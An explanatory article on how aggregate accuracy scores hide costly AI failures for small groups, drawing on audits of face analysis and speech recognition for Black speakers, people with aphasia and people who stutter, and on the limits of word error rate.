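# Evaluating AI systems on the users for whom failure is most costly

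## How an average score hides costly failures

Developers usually test an AI system on a set of items and publish an aggregate score, one number that summarises its performance over all test items or users. For a chatbot, this might be the percentage of correct answers, and for a speech recogniser, the word error rate. Buyers use the score to compare products, and engineers use it to track progress. But because it is an average, it can look good even when the system fails a small group of people badly. Some of those people also lose more from each error than other users do. A blind person who asks a phone to read a letter aloud cannot glance at the page to check. Someone who controls the lights and telephone by voice, because their hands do not work well, may have no other way to operate them.

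### Shares times error rates

An aggregate error rate is the sum, over all groups, of each group's share of the test multiplied by that group's error rate:

aggregate error = (share of group 1 × error rate of group 1) + (share of group 2 × error rate of group 2) + …

Suppose a voice assistant's users all make the same number of requests. The assistant errs on 4% of requests from 99% of its users and on 30% of requests from the remaining 1%. The large group contributes 0.99 × 4% = 3.96 percentage points to the overall error rate and the small group contributes 0.01 × 30% = 0.30, so the developer reports an error rate of 4.26%. One user in a hundred meets an error in nearly one of every three requests, though a reader of the reported figure would reasonably expect about one in 23 for any given user.

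If system A failed every request from the small group, the aggregate error rate would rise to 4.96%. If it never failed them, the aggregate would be 3.96%. The small group's results can therefore change the aggregate by at most one percentage point. Cutting the large group's error rate from 4% to 3.7% lowers the aggregate by almost exactly as much as removing every error the small group suffers. A team with a target for the aggregate therefore has no reason to prefer helping the small group, and it probably has far more recordings to help it improve the system for the large one.

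*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which 90 test items come from group A and 10 from group B. The system gets all of A's items right and all of B's wrong, yet its accuracy is 90%. The obvious remedy is a disaggregated evaluation, which measures and reports performance separately for different groups. Someone still has to choose the groups, find people from each one and decide what counts as an error.

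### Two early audits

Medicine began reporting results by demographic group before computing did. Barocas and colleagues point out that the US Food and Drug Administration requires drug companies to report trial results by race, gender and age. The US standards agency NIST tested commercial face recognition for decades on aggregate error rates and did not run its own breakdown by demographic group until 2019.

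In *Gender Shades*, a well-known outside audit, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that label a photographed face as male or female. Existing test sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, so they built a new one from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. Overall error rates ranged from 6.3% to 12.1%, but they ranged from 20.8% to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the photographs and between 61% and 72% of the errors.

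The portraits also show how much an average score depends on who is in the test. The table compares the make-up of the new set with that of IJB-A, an earlier US government benchmark, and lists the error rates that Buolamwini and Gebru measured for Microsoft's product.

| Group | Share of the parliament set | Share of IJB-A | Microsoft's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 4.4% | 20.8% |
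| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 16.0% | 6.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 20.2% | 1.7% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 59.4% | 0.0% |

Weighting each group's error rate by its share of the parliament photographs gives the 6.3% average error that the audit found. Weighting the same rates by the IJB-A shares gives 2.2%. The second figure is hypothetical, and measured error on IJB-A could differ because its photographs vary more in pose and lighting than official portraits do. Still, the change in the mix of faces alone would cut the average error rate by almost two-thirds, even though the product would fail just as often on each group.

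Two years after Gender Shades tested face analysis, *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) made a similar comparison for speech. The study ran interview recordings of 73 Black and 42 white speakers, matched for age, gender and length of clip, through recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The average word error rate, roughly the number of wrong words per word spoken, was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. The gap was just as large when speakers said identical phrases, which suggests that it comes from the part of the software that handles sound rather than from differences in vocabulary or grammar.

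There is a second result in that audit that deserves as much attention as the first. If a transcript with an error rate above 0.5 is useless, then 23% of the clips from Black speakers came out useless, against 1.6% of those from white speakers. The averages differ by a factor of less than two and the useless transcripts by a factor of fourteen. Splitting an average by group is an improvement, but what comes out is two averages, and each can hide its own worst cases. (What such failures do to people is a separate subject; Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, found that they left African American users feeling othered.)

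### What an error costs the person

All of these figures count errors. The cost of failure is the harm an error does to the person affected. It depends on how severe the consequences are if the error isn't corrected, how much the person relies on the system, how likely they are to notice the error, and what they can do to correct it.

Suppose a phone app reads a medicine label aloud and turns 10 mg into 100 mg. *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025) developed instructions for an automated judge of medical transcripts, which put this exact change in the most serious of three classes. Now suppose the app is used by a sighted man who left his glasses in the next room and by a blind woman who lives alone. The harm is the same if either of them swallows the dose, but the man can fetch his glasses and check the label if the number sounds odd. The app may be the woman's only way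 to read the label at night, and the synthetic voice sounds no different when it is wrong. She may know her usual dose, and she can scan the box again, try a second app or ring a pharmacist in the morning. The man doesn't have to do this extra work, and she will do most of it only if she already suspects a mistake.

The four parts can't simply be added together, because one can determine how much another matters. An error that the user is certain to notice and can fix in a second does little harm, however severe it would otherwise have been. A pharmacist's phone number doesn't help if nobody suspects a mistake.

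Dependence also makes usage figures hard to trust. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Gans (2026) treats the decision to adopt an unreliable tool as a comparison with the user's best alternative. The user adopts the tool when its expected error is no greater than (B − B₀)/c, where B is the value of a correct answer, B₀ is the value of the best alternative, and c is the loss from each unit of expected error. Gans does not discuss disabled users, but the formula covers them. Someone with a poor alternative has a small B₀, and so will tolerate an error rate that would make other people delete the app. Heavy use by blind customers is therefore weak evidence that an app serves them well, since it may mainly mean that they have nothing better.

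In that model, c covers both high stakes and difficulty of checking. Combining them is reasonable for a theory of adoption, but an evaluator has reason to separate them, because a developer can make errors easier to notice without making them less frequent. For example, the app could warn that a photograph is blurred.

### Rare users, hard inputs, high stakes

Discussions of this subject tend to conflate rare users, hard inputs and high stakes. The three often coincide, but any of them can occur without the others. All three are present when a person with slurred speech calls for help through a voice assistant, because the user is unusual, the audio is difficult to recognise and a great deal depends on the result.

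Rarity alone does not cause errors, since a small group whose speech resembles everyone else's gets much the same service. Among the Black speakers Koenecke and colleagues studied, the 13 from Rochester, New York, had a median error rate of 0.20, close to the 0.18 of white speakers in Sacramento, while those from Princeville, North Carolina, had a median of 0.38. The Rochester speakers used fewer features of African American Vernacular English, and the recognisers' errors seem to come from those features more than from membership of the group. Anyone can produce speech that is hard to recognise, such as a man with an ordinary accent shouting over traffic. The stakes can also be high when the audio is perfect and the speaker typical, as when a doctor dictates a dose in a quiet office.

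Underrepresentation, difficult audio and high stakes need different remedies. If a test includes too few people from some group, the evaluator has to recruit more of them. Difficult audio requires better training data and a harder test set. When the stakes are high, the evaluator has to decide how much an error should count, or whether a human should check the output. Fixing one problem may not fix another, since even a very hard benchmark of noisy recordings can leave out people with speech disabilities.

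### Unreliable across tasks

Averages also hide unevenness that has nothing to do with who the user is. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. The questions come in families of four close variants, and when a model had to answer all four variants correctly on each of four tries, the same five averaged 85.8%.

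Some drop in score is inevitable when one wrong answer in sixteen counts as failure. A model with an independent 3% chance of failing each answer would get all sixteen right only 61% of the time. The leading models do much better than that because their failures cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, roughly half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time and half from questions that it sometimes got right. Small differences in the ordinary score also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind when all sixteen answers had to be right. These figures do not describe everyday use, since Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. They do show that a model can score 97% and still be quite inconsistent on simple tasks.

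Gans illustrates why this kind of average misleads with a bridge that has equal numbers of 2-metre and 8-metre spans. The average span is 5 metres, but a person crossing the bridge walks 80% of the distance on the longer spans, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres. As with the faces in IJB-A, the average depends on what the evaluator counts.

However, these results don't show whether a model fails some people more than others. Every user who asks the question about the mugs in the picture faces the same odds of a wrong answer. A model could get a perfect score on the exam and still consistently misunderstand one speaker. Asking again may help a user when a model is merely erratic, but it does little for someone whose voice the recogniser cannot handle.

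### Word error rate

Most of the evidence on speech uses one metric, the word error rate (WER). The evaluator lines up the recogniser's output with a human-made reference transcript and counts the words substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I). WER is (S + D + I) / N, where N is the number of words in the reference.

WER = (S + D + I) / N

The sentence "there is some extra bleeding", from Ellis and colleagues, has five words. If the recogniser writes "there is some more bleeding", it makes one harmless substitution, for a WER of 1/5, or 20%. "There isn't some extra bleeding" also has one substitution and scores 20%, but it reverses the meaning and hides a complication. The accurate transcript "there's some extra bleeding" scores 40%, twice the error rate of the dangerous one, because the contraction counts as one substitution and one deletion unless the evaluator expands contractions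 before counting.

Real transcripts show the same problem. In one consultation from the study, a patient with shallow breathing was asked about swollen lips and a closing throat. The patient answered "Not throat" and went on to describe the lips, but the recogniser wrote "not so". The word error rate (WER) for the whole utterance was only 12%, but clinicians judged the impact significant because the doctor could no longer tell whether the throat was affected. Another patient's "been feeling fine actually" became "it's sitting fine actually", which had a WER of 33% but which the clinicians considered harmless. WER is a weak guide to patient safety, though not a worthless one. Over 278 utterances, those with significant impact had a WER about 15 points higher on average than the harmless ones.

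Researchers have proposed better ways to measure the severity of errors. *Beyond WER* (2026), a study of software that writes up medical consultations, adds a separate count of dialogues in which "no fever" turned into "fever" or the reverse. In *SITAR*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) grade each error by whether it leaves the situation unchanged, changes how a listener takes the words, or changes the outcome, as when "depart at fifteen" becomes "depart at fifty". But severity is only part of the harm an error does. The clinicians who worked with Ellis and colleagues had to judge each error as if it stood uncorrected and "if you could only read the transcription alone". They therefore had to assume a reader who depends completely on the transcript and cannot correct it, which is roughly correct for some users but far too pessimistic for others.

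WER can exceed 100%, because a recogniser can insert any number of words while N stays fixed. If a speaker says "no" and the output is "thank you for watching", there are one substitution and three insertions against a single reference word, so the WER is 400%. *HALAS* (2026), a collection of invented text (words in the output that nothing in the recording supports), includes utterances above 250%. WER can also exceed 100% without long inventions. *Unadapted Multilingual ASR on a Garrusi Kurdish Evaluation Set* (2026) tested a recogniser that nobody had adapted to this variety of Kurdish. Two of the five speakers had rates of 101% and 102%, even though the output as a whole was slightly shorter than what the speakers had said, because the recogniser got nearly every word wrong and added a few. So it is a mistake to subtract a WER from 100% and call the remainder accuracy.

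The score also depends on how the evaluator combines utterances. If that one-word "no", with its four errors, is scored together with a 99-word answer that also contains four errors, pooling all the words gives 8 errors in 100, or 8%, while averaging the two utterances' error rates gives 202%. Pooling is common and gives a less absurd result, but it weights speakers by how many words they say, so people who find it hard to speak have little effect on the score.

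## Transcription services tested on people with aphasia

Aphasia is a language disorder, often caused by a stroke, that affects finding and forming words. Some people with aphasia struggle to say a short sentence, while others speak smoothly but use wrong or made-up words. Aphasia often impairs writing and typing too, so dictation may be one of the few ways a person can still send a message. A person who now has difficulty reading may not notice a wrong word in the transcript.

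*Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested six transcription services on people with aphasia and on a control group. The recordings came from AphasiaBank, a research archive of interviews in which people retell stories and describe pictures. The team split each interview into turns, each containing everything the person said between two remarks by the interviewer. This produced 4,342 recordings from 321 speakers with aphasia and 1,843 from 216 controls. Speakers with aphasia averaged 27 words in 39 seconds per turn, while controls averaged 100 words in 71 seconds, so the controls spoke about twice as fast.

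All six services transcribed speakers with aphasia less accurately than controls. Microsoft's had a word error rate of 17% for speakers with aphasia and 9% for controls, while Rev AI, the best of the six, had 12% and 6%. The table gives these rates and the rates from two other methods of calculation, with the rate for speakers with aphasia first in each cell.

| Service | All recordings, words pooled | All recordings, averaged file by file | Matched recordings, words pooled |
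|---|---|---|---|
| Rev AI | 12% / 6% | 19% / 10% | 9% / 7% |
| Google | 13% / 7% | 21% / 11% | 10% / 9% |
| OpenAI (Whisper) | 14% / 6% | 23% / 10% | 11% / 8% |
| Amazon | 16% / 8% | 24% / 12% | 12% / 9% |
| AssemblyAI | 17% / 8% | 24% / 13% | 14% / 9% |
| Microsoft | 17% / 9% | 26% / 15% | 13% / 11% |

These error rates probably understate the errors that people with aphasia would encounter. Microsoft's default model stopped transcribing at long silences and had an error rate of 79%. Google's default model often returned an empty transcript and had an error rate of 57%. Mei and colleagues switched both services to better models before calculating the rates in the table. That is a fair way to compare the companies' technology, but someone with aphasia using an app built on the default models would get much worse transcripts than the table suggests. The team also discarded every recording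 with a word that the human transcribers had marked as unintelligible, because there was no complete correct transcript to compare it with. It's hard to see what else they could have done, but the rule removed some of the most difficult speech from the test.

### Pooled words and averaged files

The headline rates pool all the words in a group, a choice Mei, Choi and colleagues explain in a footnote to the audit's preprint, *Addressing Pitfalls in Auditing Practices of Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (2025). Calculating a rate for each file and then averaging those rates raises every figure by 4 to 9 percentage points. For example, Whisper's error rate for speakers with aphasia rises from 14% to 23% for the same transcripts.

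Pooling gives long recordings more weight, so the average over files can exceed the pooled rate only if short recordings have higher error rates than long ones. According to the footnote, the gap between the groups is 6 to 12 points under either method, but in the table it is 6 to 9 points with pooling and 9 to 13 without it. Pooling lowers the error rates by 4 to 6 points for controls and by 7 to 9 for speakers with aphasia, whose rates are higher under both methods.

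Neither method gives each speaker equal weight. The 98 speakers with anomic aphasia, a mild type, contributed about 15 recordings each, while the 12 with global aphasia, the most severe type, contributed about eight each. To weight speakers equally, an evaluator would have to calculate a rate for each person and average those rates.

The choice of averaging method also affects comparisons between studies. Koenecke and colleagues averaged file by file in their 2020 audit of Black and white speakers, so their 35% for Black speakers should be compared with the file-by-file figures for aphasia, 19% to 26%, rather than the 12% to 17% here. Even then, the aphasia figures come from different recordings and newer software.

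### The matched recordings

Factors other than aphasia might explain some of the gap. Men made up 58% of the speakers with aphasia and 43% of the controls, and 11% of the speakers with aphasia were African American, against 2% of the controls. Speech recognisers tend to do worse on men and on African American speakers. Mei and colleagues therefore used propensity score matching. This method estimates how likely a recording is to come from the aphasia group, given its other characteristics, and then pairs recordings from the two groups that have nearly equal estimates. They balanced age, gender, race, education, background noise and the number of words spoken, which left 1,224 recordings in each group.

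Every service still did worse on speakers with aphasia in the matched recordings, and the differences were statistically significant. Mei and colleagues describe this as consistent with their main result, but the gap shrank from 6–9 points to 1–5, a big change for a robustness check.

The likely reason is that they matched on the number of words. Saying little is a symptom of aphasia, so speakers with aphasia who talk as much as the controls will tend to be milder cases. Among the recordings with one of the five main diagnoses, the share from speakers with anomic aphasia rose from 42% to 52% after matching, and the share from speakers with global aphasia fell from 2.8% to 1%. A second matched set in the same paper, balanced only on gender, race, age and education, supports this explanation. Its average error rates were 7% for controls, 12% for people with fluent aphasia and 21% for people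 with non-fluent aphasia, almost exactly as in the full data, so demographics seem to explain very little of the gap. The smaller figure measures only how well the services transcribe people with aphasia who can keep talking.

### Cleaning the transcripts

Mei and colleagues argue that ordinary audits err by cleaning transcripts in only one way, treating a varied group as uniform, and reporting only word error rate. To clean transcripts, an auditor edits both the reference transcript and the service's output before scoring so that trivial differences don't count as errors. Nearly all auditors remove capitals and punctuation, but their other edits vary, and papers rarely describe them in full.

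Their example is a speaker who says "H- h- he he wanted to, they were um, ball" and then completes the sentence with "they were having a ball". The table below shows the reference transcript after each cleaning step. The last column gives the word error rate of a service that returns only the eight-word sentence in the bottom row.

| Cleaning step | Reference transcript | Words | Error rate of the tidy output |
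|---|---|---|---|
| None | everything the speaker said | 15 | 47% |
| Remove fillers | H- h- he he wanted to, they were ball, they were having a ball | 14 | 43% |
| Also remove fragments of words | He he wanted to, they were ball, they were having a ball | 12 | 33% |
| Also remove repeated words | He wanted to, they were ball, they were having a ball | 11 | 27% |
| Also remove repeated phrases | He wanted to, they were having a ball | 8 | 0% |

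The same output can therefore have an error rate of 47% or 0%. A service that wrote down every sound would have an error rate of 0% in every row if the auditor cleaned its output the same way as the reference. Light cleaning favours services that transcribe word for word. At the time of the test, Amazon's service kept fillers and fragments, most of the others dropped them, and Whisper sometimes dropped repeated words as well.

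With no cleaning, Rev AI had the worst error rate on speakers with aphasia, at 78% when averaged file by file. After fillers were removed, it had the best, at 20%. But fillers can hardly explain the whole change. Amazon's service left them in, so removing them from both the reference transcripts and the service's output should have made little difference to its score, but its error rate fell from 58% to 25%. Something else must have changed in the same step, perhaps the treatment of capitals and punctuation.

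The later steps give clearer evidence, though the differences are smaller. With only fillers removed, Microsoft had a lower error rate than AssemblyAI (28% to 30%). With fragments and repetitions removed too, AssemblyAI had the lower rate (24% to 26%). Both differences were statistically significant. Mei and colleagues use Whisper and Amazon as their example instead and write that Amazon wins under the most extensive cleaning, but their results show Whisper ahead (23% to 24%). Rev AI ranked first on all four cleaned versions, so a buyer who wanted the best service would have chosen it under any of them.

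### Who decides what a correct transcript is

To score a transcription service, the auditor has to pick one of those rows as the reference. Mei and colleagues surveyed people with aphasia in a support group at Boston University. Of the seven who answered, six stated a preference, and all six chose the bottom row because it came closest to what they had meant to say. The team used that version as the reference for its main results.

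This choice is reasonable because a transcript is supposed to convey the speaker's message, and a person dictating an email does not want stammered false starts in it. The choice also puts the services at little disadvantage. For three of the six, removing repeated words as well as fillers and fragments made no significant difference to the error rate on aphasia.

A speech therapist may count hesitations and repetitions to see whether a patient is recovering, so she needs a transcript that keeps them. *Evaluating ASR for aphasia*, an article due to appear in the journal Aphasiology, breaks down the errors of the speech recogniser Whisper Large-V3 by type of speech. It uses the character error rate, which counts wrong letters instead of wrong words. The rate was 25% on ordinary words and 88% on filled pauses such as "um". Giving the model a suitable prompt cut the rate on filled pauses to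 44%. A therapist who counted pauses in the unprompted transcripts would greatly underestimate how often her patients hesitated, and nothing in the transcripts would warn her.

Therapists also care which kinds of words a transcript captures. In *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Aphasia*, Kollapally and Akers (2025) scored four recognisers separately on verbs and nouns, and had two trained speech-language pathologists rate the transcripts for meaning, grammar and clinical usefulness. All four systems underrepresented verbs, according to *Task-Dependent Linguistic Measures in Aphasia Discourse* (2026). That would distort any assessment of how well a patient builds sentences.

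The right reference depends on what the transcript is for, and the same person may want different versions on different days. Some of the people Mei and colleagues interviewed, those earlier in their recovery or still in therapy, liked the idea of a rougher transcript as a record of their progress. Several wanted to be able to choose. An auditor can account for these preferences by scoring each service against both a cleaned and a verbatim reference and publishing both results.

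The "intended speech" standard also follows the speaker's intention only partly, a limit the paper doesn't really confront. The team removed repetitions because speakers did not intend them, but kept wrong words as spoken, including coinages such as "wizardess", even where the archive recorded the word the speaker was aiming for. Speakers would presumably consider the intended word correct. But a recogniser that replaced odd words with likely ones would sometimes attribute to people words they neither said nor meant, and a person with aphasia may find it hard to object. Keeping the spoken word therefore seems the safer rule.

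Mei and colleagues defend surveying only six people on the grounds that similar studies of fairness in technology interviewed 10 to 13, and that aphasia is rare, affecting 0.06% of the population. Neither argument is very strong. Six is about half of 10 to 13, and small samples in other studies do not make this one more informative. The 0.06% figure looks more like the rate of new cases per year. Kollapally and Akers cite estimates of 100,000 to 180,000 new cases a year in the United States, but over two million people living with the condition, roughly 0.6% of the population.

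All six respondents chose the cleanest transcript, which is some evidence of a wider preference. If 40% of people with aphasia preferred another version, six picked at random would all choose the cleanest one only about 5% of the time. But these six were not picked at random. They belonged to one group in one city and could manage an online survey, which probably excludes many people with severe aphasia. The survey is good evidence that some users want a tidy transcript and that auditors should ask users what they prefer, but it is weak evidence of what most people with aphasia want. The team says it is running a larger interview study.

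### Differences within the group

Averaged over the six services, the pooled error rate was 15% for speakers with aphasia and 7% for controls. Few of the speakers with aphasia had an error rate close to 15%. The table gives the rates for the five diagnoses that Mei and colleagues analysed.

| Type of aphasia | Typical speech | Speakers | Average word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomic | Fluent, with trouble finding words | 98 | 11.7% |
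| Conduction | Fluent, with trouble repeating what others say | 32 | 15.9% |
| Wernicke's | Fluent, with wrong words and poor comprehension | 19 | 17.8% |
| Broca's | Halting, in short sentences | 89 | 21.5% |
| Global | Very little speech and poor comprehension | 12 | 30.5% |

The ranking of the services also changes with severity. Whisper was third best of the six on anomic aphasia and worst on global aphasia. A clinic that bought it because of its results on mild cases would have picked the worst service for its most severely affected patients. The global group had only 12 speakers, so that ranking could easily change in another sample, but the rise in errors with severity is large and appears across the services.

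Men had higher error rates than women, and the difference was widest among people with non-fluent aphasia. The gender difference appeared in both of the audit's statistical models, but the evidence on race is inconclusive. The first model held the speaker's other characteristics and the properties of the recording constant, and it put the error rate for African American speakers 4.9 points above that for white speakers. The second model accounted for each person supplying many recordings and some people being harder to transcribe. In that model, the difference fell to about one point, too small to distinguish from zero. Only four of the control participants were African American.

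Mei and colleagues also measured silence and background noise. Pauses took up 30% of the average recording from a speaker with aphasia and 18% of the average control recording. Each extra percentage point of silence was associated with an error rate about 0.23 points higher, so the difference in pausing accounts for nearly three points of the gap between the groups. Having aphasia added another 6.6 points. Background noise had little effect, but the interviews took place in such quiet surroundings that this finding may not hold in a kitchen or a hospital ward.

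These figures are more useful to a developer than the plain comparison with controls. Poor handling of long pauses is a specific fault that engineers can look for, and it is how Microsoft's default model failed.

### What other metrics add

Mei and colleagues also scored the transcripts on nine other measures. Some, such as BLEU and METEOR, come from machine translation and compare the wording of two texts. Others count wrong characters or inserted words. The controls' transcripts scored better than those of the speakers with aphasia on every measure and with every service, so the main finding does not depend on word error rate.

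It is less clear that the extra measures capture what matters to the speaker. One of them is word information lost (WIL), which the paper presents as sensitive to meaning. If H is the number of correct words, N the number of words in the reference and P the number in the output, then

WIL = 1 − (H/N) × (H/P)

In the paper's example, the speaker says "the metrics". The outputs "metrics" and "the mets" both have a word error rate of 50%, though only the first keeps the meaning. WIL scores them differently, at 0.5 for "metrics" and 0.75 for "the mets", but only because it penalizes a wrong word more than a missing one. It doesn't account for meaning, so the useless output "the" also gets 0.5.

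Counts of inserted words are also a poor guide to invented text. Whisper, Rev AI, Amazon and Microsoft all inserted about five words per hundred for speakers with aphasia, but the team found invented text only in Whisper's transcripts. It appeared in transcripts of at least 56 recordings, 53 of them from people with aphasia. A repeated "he" and a fabricated medicine can each count as a single insertion. The researchers found the invented text by using the automatic scores to pick out 1,198 suspicious files and then checking those by hand.

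None of these measures records what happened to the user afterwards. In *Speech AI for All*, a proposal for a 2026 workshop organised with two of the audit's authors, Wenzel, Pradhan and colleagues suggest counting how many times people have to repeat themselves before a system understands them, or how often they give up. Such counts would come much closer to showing how much failures harm users, but someone has to watch people use the product to collect them, because they can't be obtained from an archive of old interviews.

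### Newer systems

Mei and colleagues collected their transcripts in October 2023, and Google has since released two successors to the model they tested, so the published error rates may well be too high for today's services. Transcription had already improved considerably before their study. *Exploring the Effectiveness of Technology‐Based Interventions in Aphasia Rehabilitation*, a 2026 systematic review, cites an earlier study with a word error rate of about 37% on continuous aphasic speech, though that study used different recordings.

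Later tests still show a gap. *Evaluating ASR for aphasia*, the largest benchmark in that review, drew on 828 people. Character error rates were up to 20 points higher for people with aphasia than for controls, depending on the type of speech, with the widest gaps in phonological and grammatical errors. French speakers with aphasia fared worse than English speakers. A master's thesis, Dupuis Desroches (2025), *Évaluation des systèmes de reconnaissance automatique de la parole*, reports the same research and compares two versions of Whisper with CrisperWhisper, a variant built to keep the fillers that other recognisers drop.

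The benchmark by Kollapally and Akers provides less evidence. Its best model had a median word error rate of about 21%, but the test set was only 21 minutes of audio, and the collection it came from also included people with dementia and other conditions. Both of these later tests used models that anyone can download. Neither repeats the comparison of commercial services, so they don't show whether the products that people with aphasia can buy today have narrowed the gap that Mei and colleagues measured in 2023.

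## Stuttered speech and transcripts with invented text

About 1% of people stutter. They may repeat a sound or syllable ("be-be-become"), stretch a sound ("mmmmom"), or hit a block, where they produce only silence or a strained breath. Stuttering varies with the situation and is often worst in formal conversations and job interviews.

Speech recognisers make different errors on different kinds of stutter. They can mistake a repeated syllable for a whole word, so that "vocabulary" becomes "vocab cab Cavaleri". When a speaker blocks, a voice assistant may treat the silence as the end of the request and stop listening, while a transcription model that receives the whole recording may fill the silence with words nobody said.

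### Cut off in mid-sentence

A voice assistant's endpointer continuously estimates whether the speaker has finished and ends the recording once the estimate passes a threshold. *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (Lea, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested Apple's speech software on people who stutter. The standard threshold cut off 3% of requests from the general public, but 23.8% of requests from 41 people with moderate or severe stutters. For seven of them, it cut off more than half. If such speakers make up 1% of users, they raise the overall cutoff rate by about 0.2 percentage points.

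The endpointer cut people off more often if they blocked more often (a rank correlation of 0.64), but blocks had no significant relation to word error rate. An audit that counts wrong words in a recogniser's transcripts of complete recordings, as the aphasia audit did, therefore can't detect early cut-off.

Lea and colleagues surveyed 61 people who stutter, of whom 41% said that voice assistants cut them off often or always. One wrote that the short time a smart speaker allows "creates a sense of having to rush which makes my speech worse", so cutting someone off can make their next request harder to recognise. Twenty-seven respondents had used a device that listens for as long as the user holds down a button, and all of them found this useful.

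The team then used recordings from 50 other people who stutter to set three thresholds that make the system wait longer. The table shows how each threshold performed for the 41 people.

| Endpointer setting | Requests cut off | Median wait after the speaker finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.8% | 0.45 seconds |
| Tuned for mild stutters | 4.9% | 1.67 seconds |
| Tuned for moderate stutters | 2.5% | 2.19 seconds |
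| Tuned for severe stutters | 0.8% | 3.10 seconds |

The mild setting adds a delay of 1.2 seconds and the moderate setting adds 1.7, though Apple's web summary wrongly lists 1.2 for the moderate setting. Many fluent speakers would dislike either delay, so it makes sense to let each user choose.

The average word error rate also rose steeply with severity, from 4.8% for people with mild stutters to 13.6% for moderate and 49.2% for severe. For the 41 test speakers, giving more weight to likely word sequences and penalising extra words cut the average from 25.4% to 12.4%. Also deleting fillers and repeated words from the finished transcript cut it to 9.9%. Neither change required training a new recogniser. However, most of the recordings were short commands, where guessing the likeliest phrase is a good strategy. In free dictation, the same preference for likely words could produce fluent but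 incorrect sentences.

Toyin, Apampa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 40 people who stutter for *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs* and found that they still complain of being cut off early, a problem the paper calls "Impatient ASR" (automatic speech recognition). About 42% of the respondents used no voice-based AI tools. According to VentureBeat, the transcription models that OpenAI released in 2025 include a detector that judges whether a speaker has finished a thought. This should handle a block in mid-sentence better than a simple silence timer, but it needs testing with people who block.

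### Real and synthetic stutters

*Lost in Transcription* (Mujtaba, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2024) tested six speech recognisers on 1,373 utterances, about 2.2 hours of speech, from videos of people who stutter. For comparison, a computer voice read the same words without the stutters. The study also added artificial stutters to 308 fluent audiobook clips from LibriSpeech, a standard test set. The table gives the word error rates.

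| Recogniser | Real stuttered speech | Same words, computer voice | Audiobooks with added stutters | Original audiobooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper (OpenAI) | 12.1% | 6.3% | 19.8% | 3.1% |
| Microsoft | 16.8% | 7.3% | 22.8% | 3.7% |
| Rev AI | 26.3% | 15.9% | 25.4% | 6.2% |
| Google | 27.5% | 6.9% | 26.8% | 7.0% |
| wav2vec 2.0 (Meta) | 38.0% | 10.1% | 25.9% | 3.3% |
| IBM | 47.6% | 16.7% | 56.0% | 19.1% |

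Every system did worse on stuttered speech in both comparisons. The first two columns probably overstate the effect of stuttering, since a person talking in an interview differs from a clean computer voice in many other ways. The synthetic set is closer to a controlled experiment because the researcher adds one kind of disfluency at a time to the same sentence and knows exactly what was added and where.

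On the synthetic speech, error rates averaged 47% for stretched sounds, 39% for fillers such as "um", about 35% for repeated words and 17% to 20% for pauses. The pause figures are misleading because IBM's recogniser had error rates of around 70% on those clips, while the other five had between 4% and 12%. IBM's system may have stopped transcribing at the silence, as Microsoft's default model did with speakers who have aphasia.

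Synthetic stuttered speech is a poor guide to which speech recogniser a person who stutters should use. On artificial stutters, wav2vec 2.0 did about as well as Google and Rev AI, but on real ones its error rate was more than ten points higher than theirs. The artificial stutters were made from LibriSpeech audiobooks, and wav2vec 2.0's developers had trained it on others from the same collection, so the underlying speech resembled its training data.

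The artificial stutters also differ from real ones. The set contains no repeated sounds or syllables, but 58.6% of the utterances that Apple's team labelled repeated part of a word, and these repetitions had the strongest correlation with word error rate (0.85). Stretched sounds were the hardest type for recognisers in the synthetic set, where the software lengthened them five- to 25-fold. Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026), in *What Counts as an Error?*, ran 11 recognisers on real stuttered speech and found that stretched sounds were the easiest type for the best of them. A synthetic block is a gap of one to three seconds, without the strain or gasping of a real one.

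Mujtaba and colleagues warn against using the synthetic set on its own. Artificial stutters can help show why a recogniser fails, but measuring how often it fails people who stutter requires recordings of their speech. People in the 2026 survey were very willing to donate recordings, which makes scarcity a weaker reason to rely on synthetic speech.

### Invented text in Whisper's transcripts

Whisper produces a transcript piece by piece, predicting each piece from the audio and the text it has already produced. When the audio contains little speech, that earlier text and patterns from the training data have more influence. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) tested an extreme case by giving Whisper recordings with no speech. Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of them, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination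 Space Projection* (2026).

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) made the problem widely known. The team ran 13,140 segments of speech, each about a sentence long, through Whisper twice, in April and May 2023. The segments came from AphasiaBank, the archive used in the later audit of six services. Invented words often change between runs, while real words tend to stay the same, so the team picked out segments where the two transcripts differed by several words and contained more words than the speaker had said. They then checked these by hand.

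The researchers confirmed that Whisper invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. One speaker described how the fire department had to rescue a father and a cat. Whisper transcribed this perfectly, then added a sentence about a "blood-soaked stroller". The researchers judged 38% of the invented passages harmful because they contained violence, made-up facts about people, or language that falsely implied authority, such as a fake web address. The true rate was probably higher, since the method misses any passage that Whisper invented identically both times.

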